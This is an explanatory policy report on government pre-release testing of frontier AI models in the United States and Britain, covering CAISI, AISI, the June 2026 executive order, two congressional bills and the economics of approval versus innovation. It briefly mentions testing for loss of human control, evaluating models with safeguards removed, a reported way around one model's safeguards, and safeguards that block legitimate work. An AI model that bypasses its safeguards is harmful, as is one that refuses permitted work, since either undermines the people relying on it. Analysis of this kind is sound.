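# Government review of AI models before release: its effect on innovation and adoption

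## What government review before release consists of

Pre-release review is any examination of an artificial intelligence (AI) model, by a government or on its behalf, before the developer makes the model generally available. The practice is little more than two years old in the United States. It covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and so far has mainly served national security. Officials want to know early whether a new model could help someone break into a power company's network or make a weapon.

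Review also has economic effects, and people disagree about whether they are positive or negative. An examination takes time, so it can delay a product, but a favourable verdict may persuade a cautious buyer, such as a bank, to start using the product sooner. The size of both effects depends on what the review consists of, which varies greatly across existing and proposed arrangements.

Innovation here means the development and release of new models and products, and adoption means the purchase and use of models that already exist. The order on AI that President Trump signed in June 2026 mentions both in a passage about "encouraging AI innovation and accelerating responsible AI adoption across government and industry", but a single rule can slow innovation and speed adoption. Suppose that a government holds every new model for one month, and that a bank which would have spent six months checking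 the model needs only four once it has the government's verdict. The developer then releases the model a month later than it would have without the review, and the bank starts using it a month earlier. If the government doesn't share its findings with the bank, both are delayed by a month. The figures are invented, but the example shows that the effect on adoption depends heavily on whether buyers can see what the review found.

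### Five forms of review

Governments have five main ways of reviewing a model. The table orders them by how much they demand of the developer.

| Form | What the developer must do | What a buyer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Tell the government that a model exists or is on its way | Nothing, unless the government publishes the notice |
| Confidential testing | Give government evaluators access to the model | At most, that testing took place |
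| Published results | Give access and accept that the findings become public | How the model did on particular tests, without a verdict |
| Certification | Satisfy a public or private assessor that the product meets a stated standard | That the product met that standard on a given date |
| Licence | Get permission first, since release without it is illegal | That the model cleared the legal minimum |

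The demands increase from the top row to the bottom, but buyers do not learn correspondingly more. Published test results can be quite informative even without a pass or fail verdict. A licence is the heaviest demand, yet a buyer may learn little from it. If no model can lawfully be sold without a licence, every model on sale has one, so the licence cannot help a bank choose between two of them. A licence also covers only what the regulator examined. A regulator that checks whether a model is dangerously good at hacking has not established how well the model summarises a loan file.

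An approval is a favourable verdict by a government body, given as either legal permission to release a model or a public endorsement. Certification only partly overlaps with approval, because the assessor may be a private firm, whose certificate does not express a government's judgement.

The European Union's AI Act already requires notification. A company must tell the European Commission within two weeks if its general-purpose model crosses a set threshold of training computation. Licensing, at the other end of the table, once had support inside the industry. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington policy institute, OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models around the time governments met for an AI Safety Summit. Federal policy then turned against regulation. CSIS now finds some agreement, centred on a milder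 rule under which developers write and publish their own safety frameworks. This rule belongs above the first row of the table, as the mildest option, because no government examines the model.

### Testing by agreement in the United States and Britain

Most government testing so far has been confidential, and developers have agreed to it voluntarily. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this testing. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. It announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, as MeriTalk noted in *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The Trump administration later renegotiated those agreements to fit its own priorities,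 and on 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published that day, outlines how a test works. The developer gives CAISI access to the model before public release, often supplying a version with its safeguards (the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests) reduced or removed. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, in classified settings if necessary. Specialists from across government give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group that CAISI convenes. The government learns more about what the model can do, and the developer may improve the product in response, though NIST describes such improvements as voluntary. CAISI can also continue assessing a model after release.

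Removing the safeguards makes sense for a security test, because it shows what the model could do for someone who had bypassed them. But it makes the results less useful to a customer such as a bank, which buys the model with its safeguards on, often as part of another company's software. Even if CAISI published every finding from such a test, the findings would describe a somewhat different product from the one the bank is considering.

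By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. This is evidence that CAISI evaluates models routinely, but weaker evidence about review before release, because the agreements also cover assessments after release and NIST did not say how many evaluations were of each kind. The announcement also did not include a standard that models must pass or a deadline for CAISI to finish.

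Britain's counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government set up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in early 2025. It tests frontier models for serious risks: help with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, loss of human control over AI systems, and safeguards that are too easy to bypass. It too depends on developers for access before release, and it has no power to stop a model from going on sale. In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested two models before release, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They then published reports comparing each model with earlier ones on biological, cyber and software tasks. For these two models, review reached the third row of the table, although both reports came out after the models were on the market.

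AISI's access may now depend partly on American rules. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), an October 2026 article in the legal publication Lawfare, lists among the unsettled points whether the new rules prevent developers from sharing unreleased models with foreign governments. If they do, even a willing developer could not give AISI early access.

### The executive order of June 2026

The rules Conner had in mind stem from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of the order is about defending computer systems against attack, and section 3, which covers new models, grows out of that concern. It gives three departments 60 days to build a review process: the Treasury, the Department of War acting through the National Security Agency (NSA),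 and the Department of Homeland Security acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA.

The departments must first develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests, for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They must also set a threshold on it above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination in consultation with several other officials, and the government is to share its assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate".

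The second task is to work out a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners", subject to protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property. These partners are organisations that get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, and the developer and the government can choose them together.

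The 30-day period in the order ends when the trusted partners get the model, and the public gets it later. News reports often describe the order accurately but less precisely, as a request for a preview before public release. The order doesn't limit how long the trusted partners may have the model to themselves, so a developer that follows the framework exactly could wait longer than 30 days before it sells to everyone. It could also wait less, because 30 days is a maximum. The number was negotiated. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, compares the signed text with a draft from May that the White House rejected. The draft allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry had pushed for 14.

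BGR highlights one other change, the addition of the Commerce Secretary to the list of officials the three departments must consult. That is a modest role for the department that houses CAISI, which NIST had described only four weeks earlier as industry's main point of contact in government for testing. American review now has two tracks, with CAISI testing models under its own agreements and the NSA deciding which models the order covers.

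Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. By its text, then, the order belongs in the second row of the table, with confidential testing. The disclaimer denies officials one source of authority for a compulsory licence, but it does not stop them from asking a company to hold a model back, and a company with large government contracts or much to lose may find such a request hard to refuse. Another clause, standard in executive orders, rules out any right that a private party could enforce in court, so a developer has no claim under the order if the government takes longer than 30 days.

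Some observers think that the practice already goes beyond the text. Conner's article for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute, argues that the United States now has a "de facto" licensing system for frontier releases. It cites OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which the company limited to a small group of partners at the government's request until the administration approved a broad launch in July 2026. Such a request is not quite a licence requirement, since a company that refused would have broken no law, but the difference may be slight for a developer planning a launch date.

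### The framework of August 2026

The 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that industry partners would come in the next day to discuss it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The official gave no details about its contents. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not disclosed the testing metrics or when companies would begin using the framework.

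*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, as one would expect from the order. The White House has also chosen not to release the framework itself, although it is not classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, so at least three developers knew something about the terms, while their customers could not read them.

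The White House does not appear to have published the framework since. It was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when Conner's article appeared. Later in the autumn the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, declined to give key documents about the framework to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act. It refused despite an agreement the two had reached in September, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

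### Two bills that would go further

Several members of Congress want to replace this voluntary arrangement with a statute, and two of their proposals would move American review far down the table. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. House Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy are behind the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act (SAFE AI Act).

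The MONITOR Act is a full licensing bill. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which in their view would formalise what the administration already does. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee the system, but independent verification organisations would carry out the evaluations. A buyer who relied on an approval would therefore indirectly rely on the competence of a private assessor.

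The SAFE AI Act would place federal evaluators inside AI companies to test models before deployment, including deployment within the company. No existing arrangement requires testing that early, and the requirement reflects a worry that a model can do harm while only its developer is using it. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The draft would also let CAISI require companies to keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, which no other bill before Congress attempts.

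As Hashim and colleagues describe the two bills, MONITOR keeps a model off the market until it is approved, while SAFE allows its release unless the Secretary blocks it. A slow regulator would therefore delay every launch under MONITOR, whereas under SAFE, if the draft works as described, even a regulator that did nothing would delay none. But MONITOR gives buyers an affirmative decision on each model, while under SAFE they may know only that the Secretary did not intervene, unless the final text requires the evaluators to publish their findings.

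The sponsors of SAFE present their bill partly as a way to get proof from companies. Maloy said that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. The remark appears in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), which the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs published with the first outline of the bill on 19 November. It also mentions civil penalties for violations, and stronger state laws would stay in force. The release does not specify who would receive the companies' evidence. A regulator is the obvious recipient, and customers may or may not see it.

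Neither proposal is close to becoming law. In early December SAFE was a discussion draft and MONITOR had only just reached the Senate. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again in the next one, which the Democrats will control. SAFE has the advantage of a Republican backer, though only one. It would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of its other measures would take effect after 18 months. Even if the next Congress passed the bill in its first week, those measures would not start until the summer of 2028.

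### What a buyer can see today

A bank about to buy a frontier model in December 2026 might reasonably want to know whether a government has examined it and what the result was, but there is no official certificate it can ask for. CAISI's agreements provide for testing and feedback, and NIST's account of them includes no certificate or other public verdict. The executive order provides for the government to share its assessments with developers and researchers, but not with customers. The bank also cannot look up whether the NSA has designated a model as covered, because the order provides for no public list. Even if the bank knew of a designation, it would learn only that the model is unusually capable at cyber operations, which is neither a good nor a bad sign for a lender.

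AISI comes closer to what a buyer would want because it has published some of its results, but it has never offered them as a seal of approval. When the British government founded the institute, it said that AISI was not a regulator and that its evaluations did not aim to designate any system as safe.

The bank is left with indirect evidence. Developers sometimes mention in their model documentation that CAISI or AISI tested a model, and may summarise the findings, but this is the seller's account. CAISI has published full evaluations of some models, notably those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025. These were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and CAISI examined them after release. An American bank can therefore read a detailed government evaluation of a Chinese model it is unlikely to buy, but has nothing comparable for most of the American models on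 its shortlist. The Center for American Progress had to cite an Axios news report for the decision that looked most like an approval, the green light for GPT-5.6.

In August 2026 a group of senators asked the administration for a public framework, grounded in statute, with rules that both AI companies and their customers could understand (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). They expected clear standards to preserve the incentive to use American models as well as the incentive to build them.

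Private assessment may fill part of the gap sooner than Congress does. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. The executive order offers a few buyers more direct help. It directs CISA to help operators of critical infrastructure, including community banks, rural hospitals and local utilities, get access to covered models where appropriate. A small bank that gets a model this way can try it on its own systems with the government's encouragement. However, the purpose is cyber defence, and nothing in the order would let the bank treat the offer as a judgement on the model's fitness for lending, fraud detection or customer service.

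## The case that approval speeds adoption

A bank that cannot tell how safe a model is can wait while others try it, offer less for it, or pay its own staff to test it. Each response slows adoption, and the first two also hurt a developer that has built a good model but cannot prove it. People who favour approval expect a verdict from a trusted public body to remove much of this hesitation. In its strongest form, their argument requires only that the government find out which models are good and tell buyers, even if the review makes no model safer.

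Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), argued in 2024 that safety promotes trust, trust promotes adoption, and adoption leads to innovation. That August, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed the company's testing agreement with the institute and called safe and trustworthy AI crucial to the technology's positive impact. Among buyers, Harriet Rees, group chief information officer at Starling Bank, has put forward a proposal for banks. She is one of two AI champions for financial services whom the British Treasury has just reappointed, according to Business Quarter's *Treasury extends financial services AI initiative* (2026). A small firm in the east of England described the underlying problem: "You don't know if you're buying something fantastic or not." It was speaking to researchers for *AI Adoption Research*, a study that Britain's Department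 for Science, Innovation and Technology updated in February 2026.

### Why buyers hold back

The economic theory behind this complaint began with Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), an attempt to explain why a car loses so much of its price as soon as it leaves the showroom. An owner learns by driving whether a car is a lemon (American slang for a bad car), but a buyer can't tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, who keep them. The cars left on sale are therefore worse than average, buyers lower their offers, and the owners of the next-best cars drop out too.

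In Akerlof's numerical example, owners withdraw their cars until none are left for sale. The quality of the cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to be sold. Suppose the price is 1. Only owners whose cars are worth 1 or less will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of 0.5. A buyer values that car at 0.75 and won't pay 1 for it. If the price falls to 0.75, more owners withdraw, and the average car on offer is worth only about 0.56 to a buyer. At any price *p*, the average quality on offer is *p*/2 and buyers value it at 3*p*/4, which is always less than *p*, so no cars are sold.

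A developer knows things about its model that customers don't, such as the results of unpublished tests. If customers can't see how careful a developer has been, they won't pay extra for care. Akerlof pointed out that in such markets, good quality raises the average for all sellers, so the reward goes mainly to the group and only slightly to the seller who produced it. A developer that spends another three months on safety therefore bears the full cost but shares the benefit with its rivals.

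The AI market has not collapsed like the used-car market in Akerlof's example, and the two differ in important ways. The owner of a used car usually sells once, to a stranger, while an AI developer wants the same customers to pay again next month. The car's owner also knows what is wrong with it, whereas a developer may not know what its model will do in a situation nobody has tried. A government that only forced developers to disclose what they know would not solve this second problem, because finding out how a model behaves in new situations requires more tests.

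### How the threat of rejection produces information

In *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (2009), Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff built a mathematical model of how approval could lead to those tests. They published it in 2010 as *Approval Regulation and Endogenous Consumer Confidence*. Their starting point was the financial crisis. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor and now a senator, had proposed a commission that would review mortgages and credit cards before sale, so that people could buy them "confident that the products they purchase meet minimum safety standards". The economist Joseph Stiglitz wanted such a commission to check whether financial products reduced risk as their sellers claimed.

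The model has a firm and a regulator. Nobody knows exactly how good the firm's product is, though the firm has a better idea than the regulator. The firm can pay for up to two tests, whose results are public, and then either submit the product or withdraw it. The firm earns money from any product it is allowed to sell, but the regulator approves a product only if it estimates that the quality is above a certain threshold.

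An example with invented figures shows how this sorts products. Suppose the firm's earlier experience is 4 successes in 10 trials with a strong product and 3 in 10 with a weak one, and the regulator requires an estimated success rate of 41%. Past experience alone gives estimates of 40% and 30%, so neither product qualifies. One successful new test raises the strong product to 5 in 11, or 45%, which is enough. It raises the weak product only to 4 in 11, or 36%, so that product needs a second success to reach 5 in 12, or 42%. If the regulator knew the earlier record, the strong product would pass about 62% of the time and the weak one about 11%.

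In the full model, the regulator does not know that record. A weak product with one success and one failure looks like a strong product with the same results. The regulator therefore rejects some of these submissions at random, often enough that a firm with a weak product gains almost nothing by submitting it. Some firms with weak products give up after a failed first test, because a second would cost more than it is likely to bring in. The regulator still approves some weak products and rejects some strong ones.

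Without a regulator, the firm in this model would start selling without running any tests, because tests cost money and do not improve the product. A regulator's power to reject the product gives the firm a reason to test, and as a by-product the public learns more about every product that reaches the market. Carpenter and colleagues stress that this would happen even if approval did little to raise average quality.

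Carpenter and colleagues then add many users, each of whom tries one product at a time and switches when it disappoints. These users are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average outcome. Carpenter and colleagues conclude that even such users move to a better product sooner if it has been approved. They may do so even when an unapproved rival starts with a somewhat better reputation, and they also respond more readily to a lower price.

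This conclusion is less certain than the one about testing. In standard models of this kind of choice, uncertainty can make an untried product more attractive, because a user who dislikes it can go back to the old one. Carpenter and colleagues get the opposite result partly by assuming that abandoning a product is costly. That assumption fits a bank that would spend a year connecting a model to its systems, but not an office worker who can open a different chatbot tomorrow.

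The theory also assumes a stronger regulator than the United States now has. In Carpenter and colleagues' account, the regulator can require firms to run tests and can keep a product off the market. CAISI can do neither, since developers submit to its tests by agreement. The MONITOR Act would bring the United States much closer to such a regulator. Users must also trust the regulator and be able to see the results easily, or the extra information won't help them. A framework with classified benchmarks doesn't meet that condition, however good the tests are.

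Two simplifications make the benefit look larger than it would be for frontier models. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out many of the costs of approval, so their model cannot show whether approval is worthwhile overall. In practice, developers already test their models at length for their own reasons, so the benefit of government review is limited to the tests it adds and the credibility it gives the results. Carpenter and colleagues cite the economist Marc Law, who found that people in American states that regulated food came to consume more of the regulated foods. That fits the theory, but those states set quality rules and tested foods without requiring approval of each product.

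### What a pass does to a buyer's decision

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a buyer is considering a single purchase in a market where half the products are good. A good product is worth +100 to the buyer and a bad one −150. A buyer who picks at random expects to lose 25 (0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 150 = −25), and so buys nothing.

Now suppose a reviewer examines 100 of these products, 50 good and 50 bad, and passes 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Then 45 good and 10 bad products pass. A product that passes has about an 82% chance of being good (45 out of 55) and an expected value of about +55, so the buyer goes ahead. The table shows what happens if the reviewer passes more bad products.

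| Review | Good products passed | Bad products passed | Chance that a passed product is good | Expected value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 50% | −25 | Decline |
| Passes 20% of bad products | 45 | 10 | 82% | +55 | Buy |
| Passes 60% of bad products | 45 | 30 | 60% | 0 | Indifferent |
| Passes 70% of bad products | 45 | 35 | 56% | −9 | Decline |

This buyer needs better than a 60% chance that a product is good, because a bad one costs one and a half times what a good one earns. A review that passes 70% of bad products improves the odds, but not enough to change the buyer's decision, so the government spends time and money without affecting adoption.

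Approval can raise adoption only among buyers who would otherwise hold back. If buyers are already willing to buy, a good review can reduce adoption. Suppose that 70% of products are good, so a buyer expects +25 from a random choice and buys without a review. If the law then requires the same strict review before sale, only 69 of every 100 products reach the market. Buyers gain, since the total value of the products rises from 2,500 to 5,400, but they have fewer products to use.

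Buyers who check products themselves can also gain. In the first example, a check as accurate as the strict review is worth 3,000 over 100 products, or 30 per product. A large bank that can run the check for 20 per product will do so without waiting for the government. A small bank that would have to pay 40 won't run it or buy the products. If a public review gives both banks the same information, the large bank saves 20 per product and the small bank starts buying.

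### Brands, trials, warranties and insurance

Even if this arithmetic is right, creating confidence may not require a government. Sellers and buyers have many other ways to do it, and Akerlof ended his article with some of them, including guarantees and brand names. These are probably enough for ordinary office uses of AI.

A brand name reassures people because disappointed customers can stop buying. The threat of losing customers works well when they notice failures quickly and the seller depends on their continued business, as with a chatbot that drafts emails. Some firms that DSIT interviewed said they trusted systems from big brands more. But a brand gives buyers little information about failures so rare that hardly any customer has experienced one, and a new developer with an excellent model has no established brand.

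Trials are better than any government test at showing whether a model suits the buyer's own work. One transport firm in DSIT's interviews tried out AI cameras on its trucks, found them unreliable and did not install more. But trials mostly reveal common failures. If a model makes a serious mistake in 1 task out of 100, a trial of 300 tasks has about a 95% chance of catching at least one. If it makes one in 10,000 tasks, a trial of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of catching none. A bank that then used that model for a million tasks a year could expect around 100 serious mistakes annually.

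Warranties can cover rare failures, since the seller promises to pay when one occurs. But the buyer must be able to prove the fault, and the seller must have promised to pay enough and be able to do so. If an AI tool's mistake made a building unsafe, a refund of the subscription would cover little of the loss. An architecture practice told DSIT's researchers that it did not know who would be liable if an AI tool made a mistake in a building design.

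Insurance also has a lemons problem, which Akerlof illustrated with health cover for Americans over 65. As the premium rises, the healthiest people drop out, and those who remain cost more to insure, which pushes the premium up again. An insurer that cannot tell safe AI models from unsafe ones may face the same spiral. In that case approval would complement insurance, because a credible approval decision would help the insurer set its price.

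Sellers could also just publish their test results. Lecture notes from MIT describe a rough inverse of Akerlof's principle, called the "Full Disclosure Principle". If sellers can prove their quality cheaply, the best one does so, which gives the next best a reason to follow, and buyers soon assume the worst about anyone who stays silent. But buyers can't easily tell whether a developer's account of its own tests is honest. An outside examiner can make the results credible, though it need not work for the government.

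Approval therefore adds the most where failures would be rare but severe and the loss would exceed what the seller could pay. Current government tests do cover rare but severe dangers, but most of that harm would fall on people other than the buyer.

### What buyers say and what they do

The argument also depends on distrust holding many buyers back. The largest survey on the subject gives mixed support. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Interviews began in November 2024, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Of the respondents, 54% were wary of trusting AI, yet 66% said they intentionally used it regularly, so many people evidently use systems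 they do not fully trust.

When a survey asked people what would make them more willing to trust an AI system, an average of 83% agreed with each of eight suggestions. Laws, regulations or policies on responsible use scored 84%, as did monitoring of the system's accuracy. Assurance by an independent third party came last, at 74%. This is still a large majority, but it is weak evidence that approval speeds adoption, because respondents gave up nothing by agreeing and the question did not mention governments or testing before release.

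In the same survey, about 27% of employees said they never intentionally used AI at work. Most of them, 58%, said that AI was not useful or necessary for their job. Only 12% said that they did not trust it, which is about 3% of all employees. Distrust was more common in several rich countries, including the United States and Australia, where 15–20% of non-users cited it. Another 14% of non-users said that AI tools were not approved or allowed, and some of their employers may have banned the tools out of distrust. Government approval might persuade those employers to allow AI, even if their employees never heard of the approval.

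Gillespie and colleagues did find a strong link between institutions and trust. In their statistical model, belief that laws and safeguards are adequate and confidence in the organisations that build and use AI predicted trust better than knowledge of AI or its expected benefits did. This is the best survey evidence for the position, but it compares people at one moment, so it cannot show that better safeguards would cause anyone to start using AI, and changes over time suggest otherwise. In the 17 countries the team surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of employees who said their organisation used AI rose from 34% to 71%, while people's view of whether the safeguards were adequate did not change.

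British evidence covers firms, which are closer to the buyers that approval would need to persuade. Between February and May 2025, researchers for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology telephoned 3,500 businesses with at least five employees, then conducted 100 longer interviews. Only 16% of the businesses used AI. Asked what prevented adoption, 71% said they had not identified a use for AI, 60% cited a lack of skills, 28% unclear regulation and 22% ethical concerns. The listed answers did not include distrust or difficulty judging a product, so the survey may understate both.

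The longer interviews covered trust directly. Some firms asked for a list of approved AI tools with a good reputation, which is close to asking for the kind of approval discussed here. One said it "would need more confidence in its reliability and accuracy" before adopting AI. But most firms said their concerns about trust had neither prevented nor delayed their use of AI. Trust was more prominent in a smaller 2026 survey of 1,320 micro and small businesses, which attributed low use to cost, skills and trust, according to SMEWeb's *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI*. The survey's sponsors included Google and Dell, which sell technology to such firms.

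AI use has grown quickly without government approval of models. Britain's Office for National Statistics reported in July 2026 that the share of businesses with ten or more employees using AI had risen from about 12% in late 2023 to about 35%. About 41% reported no barrier to adoption in the previous three months, and those that did report one cited expertise and cost more often than regulation. Still, only 10% of the businesses using AI said they used it extensively. Much of the growth may have come from uses where a mistake does little damage and a buyer needs little reassurance. If so, these figures are weaker evidence of how a bank would decide whether to let a model handle loan applications.

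The firms most likely to respond to approval are those that already want to buy. Of the businesses in DSIT's survey that planned to adopt AI, 43% named unclear regulation as an obstacle, compared with 28% overall. Among firms in finance and real estate that named it, 81% called it a significant obstacle. Approval would help these firms if it made clear what their regulators would accept. New rules that left this unclear could make matters worse. British businesses seem to recognise both possibilities. In an earlier UK government survey about 20 technologies, including AI, 28% of businesses said government regulation helped them adopt new technology, and 19% called it a barrier.

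## The case that review slows innovation

Opponents of pre-release review argue that developers will invest less in their next model if they expect delays or fear refusal. A frontier model sells well only until a better one replaces it, so a delay of a few weeks can lose the developer sales that it never recovers. Buyers then have fewer new models to choose from, so approval does little for them even if they trust it.

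### Objections to an "FDA for AI"

The American debate intensified in May 2026, when Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would require advanced models to be "proven safe" before release. He compared this with how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medicines. "FDA for AI" has become the usual shorthand for what opponents want to prevent.

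The most prominent person making this case is David Sacks, a technology investor and former White House "AI czar" who still advises the president. He said on television in June that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts" (Fox Business, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). In July the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat leading American models on several tests. Sacks responded that the country was hampering itself, partly through the push for federal agencies to approve models in advance. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). He prefers "permissionless innovation", in which companies release products freely and the government targets particular risks.

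President Trump gave a similar reason on 21 May for calling off the signing of his executive order a few hours before the ceremony. He did not want to endanger the American lead over China, and said of the order, "I really thought that could have been a blocker" (quoted in Mitchell 2026, *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*). Sacks had reportedly raised concerns about that draft, and he praised the version Trump signed in June because it forbids a new licensing regime. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance who now works at BGR Group, thought Sacks had won only a delay. He considered the two texts practically the same and thought the industry still had reason to fear that a voluntary system would become mandatory.

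Free-market policy analysts mostly accept government testing but object to letting the government block releases. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro (2026) asks Congress to give CAISI more money to evaluate frontier models. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) welcomed the June order for keeping review voluntary. But in ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), Stout warned that classified benchmarks and federal determinations could still turn into gatekeeping.

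The two developers with the most direct experience of government control have a narrower complaint. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most powerful models. Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company believed the government had heard of a way around Fable's safeguards, and said other public models could find the same minor software flaws. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers".

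Two weeks later, OpenAI restricted the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The company wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer systems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that officials would have to clear each customer individually during the preview, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval on a customer-by-customer basis*. The White House disputes this description. An official told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that no permission "is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide when to release their models.

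Both companies want the government to have some role. OpenAI said it was working with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases, and Anthropic wants a law that would let the government block unsafe models under clear and transparent rules. Sacks would object to such a law. The companies' experience is therefore good evidence against improvised control, but weaker evidence against review under a statute.

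### What review costs a developer

The most obvious cost of review is lost sales time. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* puts the life of a typical model at 10 to 15 months, so a one-month delay uses up roughly 7–10% of it. The share of revenue lost could be larger, since a model is most attractive when it is new. Castro points out that federal safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years, far longer than any AI model stays current. No American proposal calls for a review nearly that long, though the length of actual holds is a separate question.

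A month's delay hurts a developer most when its rivals do not wait. If every developer waits a month, each model arrives a month late, but so does its replacement, so each model is on sale for about as long as before. This is a particular weakness of voluntary review, because a lab that takes part ships later than one that doesn't, as an article in Lawfare on the May draft noted. The article also mentions compounding harm to American AI development. Delays would compound if a lab had to stop work during each review, but if the hold applies only to release, the lab can still use the new model to help build the next one.

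Compliance costs include staff time, documents, secure facilities and special versions of the model for evaluators. Compliance can also require changes to the product. OpenAI made significant changes to GPT-5.6 at the government's request before its full release, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Fable 5 came back after a few weeks with new restrictions that made it hand requests to weaker models more often. If safeguards block legitimate work, compliance also makes the product worse for customers.

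A developer has already spent most of the money for a model by the time it submits the model for review, so if it is refused, it loses the revenue and saves almost none of the expense. Often the developer would fix the problem and apply again, and the refusal would only add a delay. Some refusals would also spare the developer lawsuits and damage to its reputation. Refusals that have nothing to do with the model are more worrying. Castro cites Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, which he thinks would have looked very different if the government could easily have held up all of the company's commercial releases.

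Uncertainty about the rules also burdens developers, even those whose models would pass. Anthropic worked with the American government and AISI on testing Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but still had to withdraw the model days after releasing it. This was a recall rather than a pre-release review, but it makes any earlier review less valuable, because a developer that cooperates cannot count on keeping its model on the market. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, complains that nobody knows what made these models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. He also dislikes FDA-style approval, but says it at least comes with published reasons, a chance to appeal and limits set by Congress.

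Uncertainty can stop a project that is profitable on average. Suppose a model costs 80 to develop and will bring in 110 if the coming rules are mild and 70 if they are strict, with equal chances. A developer that starts now has expected revenue of 90 and an expected profit of 10. A developer that waits for the rules will build the model only if they are mild, so it has a 50% chance of a profit of 30, or an expected profit of 15. Waiting is better unless it costs more than 5. Some evidence suggests that firms behave this way. Gans (2024) cites a study by Galasso and Luo in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability law.

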